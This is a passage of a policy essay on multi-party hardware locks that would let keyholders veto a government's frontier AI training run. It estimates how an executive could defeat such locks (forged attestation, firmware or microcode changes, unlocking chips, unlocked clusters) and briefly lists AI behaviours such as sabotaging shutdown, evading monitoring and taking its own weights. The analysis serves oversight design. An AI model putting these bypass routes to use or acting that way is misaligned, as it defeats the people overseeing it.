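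One of their methods is compute accounting, which compares the work a data centre could have done with the work its operator can explain. In 30 days, the 100,000-chip cluster can do about 10^26 FLOP. If inspectors can verify 90% of that, about 10^25 FLOP remains unexplained each month, enough for a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP in ten months. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, accept this logic but warn that compute accounting will become harder to rely on as training methods improve, because a smaller unexplained remainder will be enough for a violation.

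Experts disagree widely on whether hardware could do this reliably between states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* cites estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

### Judging a secret run

Some of a military run may well be too secret for the keyholders to examine, and the executive will say that all of it is. The keyholders can still learn a good deal without seeing the weights or the data.

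Confidential computing lets two parties agree on a test program, feed it encrypted inputs and receive only the result. The project supplies the model, the board supplies the test questions, and neither sees the other's material. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI company Anthropic. However, the UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that the technology would keep secrets from every state.

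A less elegant alternative is a small, isolated data centre that both sides trust. The board provides the computers and guards them against interference, while the project's security staff control the outer room and check that only the agreed result leaves. That result might be a single "pass" or "fail". The hash in the request ties the tested model to the one in the run, so the project cannot submit a less dangerous model for testing.

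This works best when any dangerous ability would be unintended. A military may want a model to have the very ability being tested, such as breaking into computer networks, so a "fail" would only mean that the training had worked. The keyholders would have to judge the precautions instead, such as who can use the model, whether it can get out of its test environment and what happens if it does. A few of these checks could be automated, but most would require at least some keyholders to see secret documents.

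### When to ask for approval

Approving a run at the start is easiest to organise, and it gives the keyholders their only chance to reject the data or the program before any computing happens. But they would be approving a model that does not yet exist, and Shavit wrote in 2023 that nobody could reliably predict a model's abilities from the size of its training run.

Requiring approval at fixed amounts of compute suits the hardware, because a chip can count its operations and stop at a set number. Equal steps of 10^25 would mean ten approvals for a run of 10^26, or one every three days on the 100,000-chip cluster. Models tend to improve with each multiplication of compute rather than each addition, so it makes more sense to require approval at the start and then at 1, 2, 4 and 8×10^25, for a total of five. However, the last full step, from 4 to 8×10^25, would take more than 11 days, so the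 keyholders would still need short, automatically renewed licences between the main approvals.

Requiring approval after capability tests comes closest to addressing what the keyholders want to know. But a chip cannot detect whether a model has become dangerous, and tests can miss abilities that nobody thought to look for. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore prefer compute as the trigger for approval. Scher and Thiergart would ideally require a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to build, but they think the science is not ready.

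The methods work better together. The keyholders approve the program, the data and the first compute allowance. At each doubling of compute, the chips stop, the project submits its test results, and training resumes only if enough keyholders sign. If the tests are late or inconclusive, the chips stay off, so the project has a reason to run good tests on time.

Reinforcement learning needs a separate schedule because it can change a model's abilities with comparatively little compute. One of the treaty proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* bans training above 10^24 FLOP but sets a lower limit, 10^23, for training after the first phase. The 100,000-chip cluster does 10^23 FLOP in about 42 minutes. The keyholders could not meet that often, so during reinforcement learning they would have to rely mainly on frequent automatic tests. Under the rules, a bad result would stop the next renewal until they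 had reviewed it.

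## How long a lock can hold against the government that owns it

Most locks protect an owner from outsiders. A thief who attacks a bank's safe has to finish before the guards arrive, and the bank can repair the damage afterwards. In a national AI project, the attacker is the government that owns the lock, and it can use national laboratories with equipment that few thieves could afford.

If the keyholders will not sign, the government can restart training in four general ways. It can defeat the lock on the chips it has, order the chip maker to remove it, bring in chips that never had it, or have new chips made.

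### What researchers did with secure hardware in their hands

Nobody has built a multi-party lock on training, so the nearest evidence comes from confidential computing, which is also meant to keep a machine's operator out. It relies on attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of the software it is running so someone elsewhere can check it. A safety board would need such reports to know whether a lock was still in place.

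In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) broke the attestation on current Intel server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000, where earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted the key behind one machine's reports and could then sign false reports for any other machine. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running jobs with no protection. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a news report that describes it as a three-minute attack. The attack also requires control of the operating system, which a data centre's owner already has.

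In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintained that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD took the same view, according to SecurityWeek. Intel also told the researchers that it could not fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update, so the researchers expect the weakness to last.

The companies' position is reasonable for ordinary customers, who trust the cloud provider's guards and worry about hackers. Some users have responded to the attack by checking that a machine is in a building they trust. A safety board cannot do this, because the people it is trying to stop own the building.

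Nvidia's own protections have improved. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 left its memory and its links to other chips unprotected, and that the next generation encrypts both. By August 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) had described multi-chip systems that encrypt these links. But outsiders still verify these systems partly through the Intel processor beside the Nvidia chips, the part that Chuang and colleagues broke.

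Some attacks do not need physical access. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* (2026) describes how someone sharing a machine with a victim could steal cryptographic keys from the graphics card's memory.

These findings are worse for encrypted weights than for a licence lock. A chip that only checks licences holds no secret that could approve a run, but the sealed processors in the flexHEG design hold secrets that they use to decrypt weights and to identify themselves to one another. If a laboratory extracted those secrets, the executive could move the half-trained model to unlocked machines or pass off an unlocked chip as a locked one.

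### Tamper resistance and tamper evidence

A tamper-resistant device is hard to open without destroying the secret inside, while a tamper-evident device is certain to show that someone has opened it. The seal on a medicine jar is tamper-evident but easy to break.

Petrie and colleagues want their enclosure to do both. If its sensors detect an intrusion, a circuit wipes the secrets on both chips, including the key with which the device signs its reports. They keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The intrusion could optionally also blow many microscopic fuses and permanently disable the AI chip.

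A technical veto needs tamper sensors that blow the AI chip's fuses, disabling it when someone opens the enclosure. If the sensors only wiped its keys, an executive who opened the enclosure could still use the chip, now without the lock. Wiping would protect the encrypted weights, provided that every device holding their key lost it too. The drawback of blowing the fuses is that a false alarm would also destroy an expensive chip, so the project's engineers would have a legitimate reason to ask for less sensitive sensors.

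Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for tamper evidence because nobody can promise perfect resistance. Ansari expects companies and well-funded criminals to mostly comply if breaking the lock costs more than obeying the rules. States with specialised semiconductor laboratories can open and alter individual chips whatever the designers do, so the realistic aim is for their attacks to leave traces that inspectors can find. Ansari's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors try to detect the diversion of nuclear material but cannot physically prevent it.

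This is a sensible standard for a treaty, because other governments can respond to what the inspectors find. A domestic safety board would have to take its evidence to a court, the legislature or the press, and the executive could keep its inspectors out of the building. The board would still get some evidence, because every chip has to supply a fresh random number each time its licence is renewed, and keyholders would notice if chips stopped renewing. The project could explain a few hundred missing chips as breakdowns, but ten thousand would be much harder to explain, especially if the keyholders had asked to examine the broken ones.

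### Unlocking the chips one by one

A lock in the chip's circuits should last far longer than one in the scheduler, because somebody would have to alter each chip separately to break it. Ansari thinks doing this to thousands of chips would be economically implausible even for a highly capable state.

However, the executive could complete a training run without unlocking the whole cluster. There are no published figures for how quickly a laboratory could alter these chips, so this example assumes, for illustration only, that government laboratories could unlock 20 a day. Unlocking all 100,000 would take nearly 14 years. But if each chip was used for training as soon as it was unlocked, the project would complete 10^26 FLOP in about 18 months, with fewer than 11,000 chips unlocked. If the run was already 60% complete and the engineers had usable weights, finishing it would take about 11 months.

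Adding laboratories would shorten the work less than proportionally, because the number of working chips grows every day and the total computation done grows with the square of the time. Unlocking 200 chips a day instead of 20 would cut the 18 months only to about five and a half. Work on this scale might involve a few hundred people, and the keyholders would see that the chips no longer appeared in the renewals.

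All of this assumes that every chip needs separate work. A flaw in the lock's design would be present in every chip, and a team as small as the six authors of the TEE.fail poster might find it. Ansari suspects that Petrie's small security blocks leave too little room for the defences that makers of smartcards and payment terminals have found necessary. An enclosure has more room for them because the designers can concentrate the protection in one place.

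A government could also have someone add a hidden bypass to the chips during design or manufacture. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states because it affects a whole production run. It would also let the government get past the lock almost immediately after the keyholders refused. Petrie and colleagues propose making the design fully open to inspection and monitoring the supply chain. The board could also have an independent laboratory dismantle a few chips chosen at random. If every chip had the bypass, the sample would contain it, but the laboratory would still have to recognise it.

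### An order to the chip maker

If the lock is in the firmware, the chip maker can remove it by signing a version without the licence check. A fair guess is that writing, approving and installing that version would take a few dozen people two weeks. The work would cost very little, and outsiders would have no particular reason to notice it because chip makers routinely release firmware updates.

The board's evidence depends on the same company. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* explains that attestation reports trace back to the manufacturer's root of trust, the keys it vouches for. An accurate report would reveal the new firmware version, but a company under orders might help the executive produce a false one. An independent check would be difficult. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, which reconstructs how Nvidia's confidential computing works,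 describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect.

A government might even get past the lock without the company's help. In February 2025, Google found that AMD processors used a weak method to check signatures on microcode, the lowest layer of a processor's instructions. This made it possible to load malicious microcode, according to a timeline on Unmitigated Risk, a personal blog.

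The board can close this route by building the licence check permanently into the silicon or by having the chips accept only firmware that the keyholders have also signed. Otherwise, the veto lasts only as long as the manufacturer is willing and legally able to refuse the government.

### Chips that never had a lock

The US executive branch could easily find unlocked chips in its own country. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told the science magazine Nautilus that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months and more than 100,000 chips at a single site. He also said OpenAI has more hardware than all of China.

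The government could rent or commandeer a commercial data centre of that size. Moving the data and the training program might take a month, and the engineers could then run the 29-day job from scratch. If they had a readable copy of the weights from day 25, they would need to run only the last four days of training. Buying the chips would cost about $3 billion at an assumed price of $30,000 each, but borrowing existing ones would be much cheaper.

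A new cluster would be hard to hide, since 100,000 H100s draw more than 125 megawatts, not counting cooling. Switching an existing cluster to a government's model might not be visible from outside, because the cluster draws about the same power no matter whose model it trains. The operator's staff and any customers who lost capacity would know. If the chips already belonged to an intelligence agency, neither group would be much of a safeguard.

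The stock of unlocked chips is still growing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that American export policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, a slightly older Nvidia chip that remains well suited to large-scale training. Putting locks in new chips later would not affect these H200s. A rival could keep training on them, which would also give an American president a reason to override the board.

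To close this route, the lock or an equivalent restriction has to cover every large cluster the executive could get hold of, including private ones. Finding these clusters should be possible, because AI chips leave long paper trails. Fithian points out that a business that spends $10 million on computers will report it to the tax authorities to get the deduction. In a national project the tax authorities work for the executive, so the board would need its own copy of the register.

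### Making new chips

Once every existing cluster is locked, the executive's only option is to have new chips made. How long this takes depends mostly on who is willing to help. If the manufacturer still had an older design without the lock, it could resume making those chips, and the project might fill a data centre in about a year. That estimate is another guess, and it assumes a factory makes room for the order.

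A government that had lost its suppliers would need much longer. Ansari notes that in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominated the most advanced production, with Samsung and Intel as the only other producers. According to one assessment in the same paper, Chinese self-sufficiency is "years if not decades away", but according to another, recent Chinese chips are approaching parity with Western designs.

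China's experience suggests that quantity is a bigger obstacle than quality. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, the H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's best chip, so four Huawei chips do roughly the work of three H200s. But about a million H200s were on offer, and Chinese factories were expected to make fewer than half that many comparable chips in a year. A fifth of half a million chips would still fill a 100,000-chip data centre, so being cut off from the best machines would slow a large state down without stopping it.

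Concentrated supply helps the board in another way, because thousands of people in several countries would know about a large order for unlocked chips. That advantage may shrink as more countries learn to make their own chips.

### The quickest route sets the delay

The table combines these guesses for a fresh run of 10^26 FLOP. All the times are illustrations.

| Route | Time until the run is finished | Main cost | People who must know | Visibility |
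|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocking 20 chips a day | 18 months | Specialised laboratories | Hundreds | Chips drop out of licence renewals |
| New firmware from the maker | Six weeks | Very little | Dozens | Low |
| Existing unlocked chips | Two months | Rent, or $3 billion to buy | Hundreds | Moderate, or low at a secret site |
| New unlocked chips | 13 months | Billions of dollars | Thousands | High |

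On these guesses, the lock would hold for six weeks. Making the circuits twice as hard to alter would not extend that. Closing the firmware route would extend the delay to two months, and bringing every large cluster under the lock would extend it to 13 months. Tougher chips would be worth spending money on only after those changes, and the board would have to worry about new production at the same time.

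The executive can also try several routes at once. Suppose two routes are independent, and each is equally likely to take three months or nine. Each route takes six months on average, but the faster of the two takes four and a half months on average. An estimate for any single route will therefore overstate how long the lock can hold.

An executive who expects the keyholders to refuse could secretly start work on breaking the lock before they do. If that work takes six months and begins five months before the refusal, the lock will hold for only one month after it.

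Six months is much longer than a 29-day run, but a government determined to train the model would simply wait. The delay therefore helps only if others can use it to intervene. Suppose again that a court needs three months to rule. If the keyholders notice missing chips one month into a six-month effort, the court can rule with two months to spare. If they notice after four months, the ruling comes a month too late. Detecting the effort a month earlier helps the board as much as making the lock hold a month longer, and probably costs less.

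Arms controllers make a similar calculation when they estimate a country's breakout time, which is how long it would need to build a nuclear bomb after deciding to break its commitments. *AI Breakout Time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes designing an AI pause around the same idea and cites the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a precedent. The post attributes the deal's collapse mainly to political pressures unrelated to this part of its design. If that is right, the design was not the main problem, but a lock on a national project would still have to withstand political pressure.

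### The hardwired pause

The most durable arrangement would leave the executive with no training chips to unlock. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years on training new frontier models. Factories would stop making chips that can train such models and instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models but are practically useless for training.

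This is possible because training and inference work differently. In training, every chip has to share its results with all the others before the next step can begin, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author of the proposal, told Nautilus that training also needs certain operations that an inference-only chip would restrict. The chips could be set up to run only models that had passed safety standards.

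The startup Taalas already sells the most extreme version, a card with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fixed permanently in the silicon. Taalas claims that the card produces about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, but nobody had independently tested this when AI Central's *Hardwired* described the product. The model is about 50 times smaller than the largest Llama 3.1. Such chips sell poorly when better models keep appearing, but three people who helped write the proposal argue in Mint that a pause would make the chips a better investment.

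Their main argument for feasibility is that the supply chain is concentrated. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. A handful of governments could therefore control the supply of new chips.

The authors also think that cheating on a useful scale would be hard to hide. Training a model well beyond Astra would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and the cheater would have to convince the world that the chips were all being used for something else. The authors concede that training a small model on a single computer might go undetected.

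Until inference-only chips replaced the existing ones, governments would have to find and register nearly all the existing chips and verify that they were not being used for training. Fithian admits that the tools for this are still under development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a rival plan, would rely on tracking chips and checking their use for as long as its limits on training lasted. Under the hardwired pause, the need for this monitoring should shrink as the old chips disappear.

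Once the training chips were gone, a head of government who wanted to train a new model could not do it by dismissing a keyholder or replacing firmware. The government would have to restart a supply chain for training chips and then make 100,000 or more. This might take less than a decade, because the factories and lithography machines would still be in use making inference-only chips, and someone might have kept the old designs. The length of the delay would depend on whether foreign suppliers and inspectors could stop a factory from switching back, and the authors themselves say that chip production would need strict monitoring.

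The plan also needs the consent of the governments it would restrain. It covers only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided that each can verify the other's compliance. Holliday thinks that the United States could pause alone for a while, but Fithian says that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than getting it to agree. The Center for American Progress similarly says of slowing AI in general that important groups may not engage until Washington or Beijing treats it as a priority.

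A hardwired pause cannot help a board already in a dispute with a president, because a president who has decided to continue training will not agree to one. It could bind that president's successors, who would inherit a country without the machines for training, but it would do so even if they had good reasons to train. The proposal's only flexibility is a set of internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training chips for declared projects.

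In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published before the proposal, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue for narrower measures. They want any intervention to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible and to avoid creating powers that could concentrate control in a few companies. The hardwired pause does fairly well on the first test, since people could go on using approved models, but worse on the second. According to the proposal itself, the companies whose models were already approved could become privileged monopolists unless regulators prevented it.

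Inference-only chips might also help with training. In reinforcement learning, a government could use a large inference fleet to run the model's attempts at tasks and a few hidden training chips to update its weights. Fixing one model in the silicon would largely prevent this, because the attempts have to come from the latest version of a model that keeps changing. However, even the Taalas card has room for small fine-tuning additions to its fixed model. A chip that accepted any weights would offer much less protection.

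*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, a June 2026 article from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, raises the broader objection that knowledge, once it has spread, "cannot be uninvented". The hardwired pause controls chips but not knowledge, so better training methods would gradually weaken it. If efficiency kept tripling each year, then after ten years two chips could supply the raw computation for a job that had once taken 100,000. At the 1.5-fold yearly improvement that Rahman assumes under a treaty, the job would take about 1,700. That is far fewer than the authors assume in their argument about detection, and they accept that how long the pause could last depends partly on these gains.

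## Keyholders the executive cannot replace or compel

Dividing a key among several holders restrains a head of government only if enough of them can refuse approval and remain keyholders afterwards. An executive who can quickly collect the required approvals, say four out of five, has no reason to alter chips or borrow a data centre.

The candidate keyholders can be compared by whether the executive can dismiss them, give them orders, punish them for refusing, or finish the training without them. The comparisons below are judgements about the United States.

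| Keyholder | Dismiss | Order | Punish | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project scientists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after finding replacements |
| Appointed officials | Usually | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Legislators | No | No | Mostly by political means | Yes, unless they cut off the money |
| Judges | No | No | Rarely | Yes, by defying the court |
| Company officers | Not directly | Sometimes | Yes | Harder if the company makes the chips |
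| Allied governments | No | No | Yes | Harder if they host or supply the chips |
| Rival governments | No | No | Only by risking a wider conflict | Yes |
| International body | Not alone | No | Yes, through money and sanctions | Harder if its members supply the chips |

### Scientists, officials, legislators and judges

The project's scientists would probably be the first to know that something was wrong with a model, but they are the weakest keyholders because the executive pays them and can revoke the security clearances they need to see the run. They would therefore be more useful to a board as witnesses than as keyholders.

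Appointed officials, such as the head of a regulator, are only a little stronger as keyholders. A statute can forbid the president to dismiss them without good cause, but in 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several agencies who were protected this way, and they had to sue to try to get their jobs back. If a keyholder won such a case after a year, a 29-day training run would have finished long before the ruling.

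Dismissal matters less if the key belongs to the person and not to the office. The chips check only the signature, not whether the signer still has a government job. Firing an official who keeps a personal signing device at home therefore gains the executive nothing, but if officials must hand in their devices when they leave, a successor can sign the same day. The drawback of personal keys is that the executive can truthfully say that a private citizen whom nobody can remove has a say over national defence. Police could also search the official's house, so the device should require a memorised code.

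A president cannot dismiss legislators or give them orders. Members of the president's party may still yield to pressure, so a sensible scheme would give keys to leaders of both parties. However, in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the "legislative veto", which let one chamber of Congress cancel an executive decision without passing a new law. A key held by the Speaker of the House would look much the same. It would be legally safer for Congress to give the keys to outsiders and keep its power to stop funding the project.

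Federal judges serve for life, and only Congress can remove them. They already approve some secret government actions in advance, such as surveillance in intelligence cases. But judges need a legal standard to apply, so they could decide whether the project had run the tests a statute required. They have no special ability to judge whether the results were alarming.

### What happened to a company that refused

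In principle, company officers are safer keyholders than government officials because the president cannot fire them. That protection weakens if the government owns part of the company, and Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) notes that the federal government has begun taking stakes in technology firms. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showed other ways a government can put pressure on a company.

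The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) traces the dispute to contracts worth up to $200 million each that the Department of Defense awarded to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. The department later asked the companies to allow the use of their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow two of these uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

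On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to give way. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), he threatened that the Pentagon would either cut ties and label the company a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to force it to tailor its model to the military's needs. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official saying the law would compel Anthropic to allow military use "if they want to or not".

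Anthropic refused, and the government carried out the first threat. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Hegseth determined on 3 March that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. The department's chief information officer then ordered Claude removed from department systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in department work.

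The government had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the designation under one statute, which defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. That statute covers "any person" who might manipulate a product's design, and the majority held that using training to build restrictions into Claude was manipulation, whatever the motive.

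The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had been worried about foreign saboteurs. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports her warning that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

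Anthropic's restrictions on Claude are the closest thing in 2026 to a private technical veto over a government. Anthropic had trained some of them into the model, and the appeals court found that these had stopped Claude from performing tasks that government users requested. The government responded by getting rid of the product. It could do so because other leading companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, as Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*.

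A company that held a key to the project's chips would be harder to replace, but not necessarily safer from government pressure. Rozenshtein notes that the government's two threats against Anthropic contradicted each other, since the first treated the company as a danger to the supply chain and the second as a supplier the country could not do without. The government would face no such contradiction with a keyholder whose signature the training run needed. It could not turn to another company, so it would have strong reason to compel the keyholder to sign.

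The ruling could also lead to a chip maker being excluded from defence work if it added the lock on its own initiative. If restrictions trained into a model count as manipulating its design, a court might say the same about a chip that stops computing when outsiders withhold approval. The chip maker would be much safer if Congress had required the lock.

The case also shows how long courts can take. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and 17 days later the California court issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the full ruling. The Washington court refused a request for a similar order. The full rulings took 171 days in California and 200 in Washington. A 29-day training run restarted on the day of the lawsuit would have been more than half finished by the time of the preliminary injunction.

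The judges' disagreement is relevant to whether judges would make good keyholders. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that President Trump had nominated both judges in the majority and President George H. W. Bush the dissenter. This does not show that loyalty decided the case, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling under the other statute. A scheme with several judges should still include nominees of more than one president.

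### Can a government compel a signature?

The government never tested its second threat against Anthropic, so the law remains uncertain. Rozenshtein explains that the main compulsion power of the Defense Production Act, which Congress had last extended to September 2026, lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers, which is routine. It also lets the president control how a company distributes its goods and services and force it to accept a contract. Presidents have barely used this allocation power since the Korean War.

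The government's authority under the Act depends largely on whether it is demanding an existing product or a new one. Claude without its contractual restrictions might count as the same product on different terms. A version of Claude retrained to remove its built-in restrictions looks much more like a new product, which the Act does not clearly allow the government to demand. The Act's regulations let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply, though the Commerce Department can direct otherwise.

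The same reasoning suggests how to design a company's role in a veto:

- If the company has signed a licence every week, the government can call one more signature an existing service.
- If the company has never made firmware without the licence check, an order to write it is a demand for something new.
- If the company has an older version without the check, the government can ask for that.

A chip maker is therefore in a stronger legal position if no unlocked version of its product has ever existed. Congress could protect a company keyholder more directly by exempting its signature from the Act.

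The US government has tried to compel a keyholder through the courts before. In February 2016, at the FBI's request, a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would weaken the passcode protection on a dead gunman's iPhone. An iPhone accepts only system software that Apple has signed, so the FBI could not install such software without Apple. Apple contested the order. About six weeks after the order, the FBI said it had got into the phone with outside help, and it dropped the request. In a separate case in New York, another magistrate judge refused a similar request because granting it would have given the court "authority that Congress chose not to confer", as Rozenshtein quotes the ruling.

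No appeals court decided whether the government could force Apple to sign. The FBI had relied on the All Writs Act, a general statute that helps courts enforce their orders, whereas the Defense Production Act expressly gives the president power to compel. The government would therefore have a better case against a chip maker than it had against Apple. The FBI also found another way into the phone while the lawyers were still arguing, so it did not need to win.

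Even a company with a good case may sign first and sue afterwards. Rozenshtein expects that a company facing a formal order would comply under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. Getting one can sometimes take only days. On the 100,000-chip cluster, five days of computing would complete about 17% of the example run. If each licence covered 10^24 FLOP, a forced signature would authorise only 1% of the run, which would give the keyholder some time to get to court.

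### A legal order in June

Anthropic held out against the Pentagon in February, at considerable cost, but complied when the government sent it a legal order in June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Under export control rules, the company had to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer.

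Anthropic openly disagreed with the order. The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic believed it involved a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards that had exposed only minor, already known software flaws. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, reports that the company called the situation a misunderstanding and said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

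The order covered only foreign nationals, but according to Mondaq, Anthropic could not distinguish American users from others, so the ban in effect applied to everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

In February, Anthropic refused a customer's contract terms. In June, it received what it took to be a binding legal order and obeyed within hours. That order was to stop an activity, but a company might well obey an order to sign a licence just as quickly. If the executive wanted a company's signature, it would therefore do better to issue an order than to negotiate. Company officers are useful keyholders mainly where the law gives the executive no power to order them to sign.

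### Who holds a kill switch

In the June case, the executive used a power to stop someone else's model. Most proposals for AI "kill switches" would strengthen this kind of power, whereas a veto over the executive lets someone else stop the executive's model.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill, would let the secretary of homeland security order shutdowns after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The president can dismiss all three at will. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, officials would have no direct access to a developer's servers. The developer would have to keep the technical means to throttle or shut down its own system, and use them when ordered.

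Under the bill, the secretary could act if, for example, a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring or gained unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended behaviour that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage would also count. The response would have to be proportionate, so a company might at first have to disable only one capability.

The bill would probably not cover a national AI project. It covers a company only if the company offers the system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it, and a secret government model would meet neither condition. The bill might not cover the Hugging Face breach that prompted it either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and the breach began in a test of an unreleased model.

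As of 26 November the bill was still in committee. Ted Lieu, the Democrat who introduced it with a Republican colleague, wanted it passed before the end of the current Congress. In January he will join his party's House leadership. The president cannot dismiss him or give him orders, so he would be a stronger keyholder against an executive override than the official who would control the switch under his bill.

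Measures elsewhere follow the same pattern. A British MP has proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, according to Mondaq. The amendment would let the government shut down an AI system, or the data centre running it, if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the system was compromised and likely to cause widespread disruption to critical infrastructure or harm to human life. The European Union's AI Act already lets authorities order a high-risk system to be withdrawn in some circumstances.

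Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that the American power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency. He is mostly concerned about regulation that discourages companies from exceeding the required standard. The power could also weaken a multi-party veto, because an executive who can shut down a keyholding company's commercial products has another way to put pressure on it.

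Still, a stop power would be useful to a safety board if someone else decided whether to restart. Congress could let a secretary order a shutdown but require chips that cannot resume training until four of five keyholders have signed. In a national project, the executive could then stop training alone but would need the keyholders' approval to restart it.

### Keys held abroad

Every domestic keyholder is subject to laws that the executive enforces. The strongest argument for keys held abroad is that they avoid this problem. If the holders live in several countries, no single government can command them all. An American president can dismiss an American official and prosecute an American company, but cannot do either to another country's minister.

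In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies carry out the largest training runs together, in facilities with extensive security controls. This arrangement might allow for keyholders the executive cannot replace or compel. Belfield argues that such a project could be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a single state or by large technology companies. It would begin with an agreed pilot and then expand.

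If each partner also held a key to the chips, a disagreement about safety could stop the run. Without keys, the partners would depend on whoever controlled the building. Belfield also proposes that domestic regulators approve large runs in advance, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. In a joint project, several governments could approve runs together.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that their sealed processors could enforce such an arrangement if milder measures, such as sharing verified facts about each other's models, were not enough to calm a dangerous rivalry.

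If the United States and four other governments hold keys and all five must sign, each has a veto. If a majority is enough, the United States needs only two of the other four. A president would find the majority rule much easier to accept, but it gives little protection if two of the partners depend heavily on the United States.

Washington cannot dismiss allied keyholders, but it can pressure them by threatening tariffs, sharing less intelligence or withdrawing troops. It can also withdraw access to its best models, as the June order showed when it cut off British users without warning. Petrie and colleagues describe a way to remove that last threat. A developer could place an encrypted copy of a model on sealed machines in an allied country. The ally could then use the model privately, with access that could not be revoked, but could not copy it or remove its safeguards. An ally with such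 access would have less to lose by refusing to sign.

Some allies could also be hard to bypass. According to Belfield, many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods he compares them with has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A country with one of these chip companies could stop supplying a partner that broke the agreement. The partner could still use the chips it had, but would find it much harder to replace them or build a larger cluster.

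A rival government would be the keyholder least likely to give in to American pressure. But it might also refuse every request, since it would gain from any delay, so its refusals would be weak evidence that a run was unsafe. The arrangement makes more sense if it is mutual, as it was for Critch and Krueger's two imaginary institutes, because a government that blocks a run out of spite can then expect its own runs to be blocked.

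An international body might judge the evidence more fairly than a single foreign government, but its staff are citizens of member states, which also fund it. In 2025 the United States sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court, so holding international office does not protect someone from punishment by a powerful state. Petrie and colleagues say it is extremely difficult to find or create a body that all the major powers would trust, which is one reason they want the hardware to act as the trusted third party. Someone still has to set the hardware's rules, so this does not entirely remove the difficulty.

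### Three domestic keys and two foreign ones

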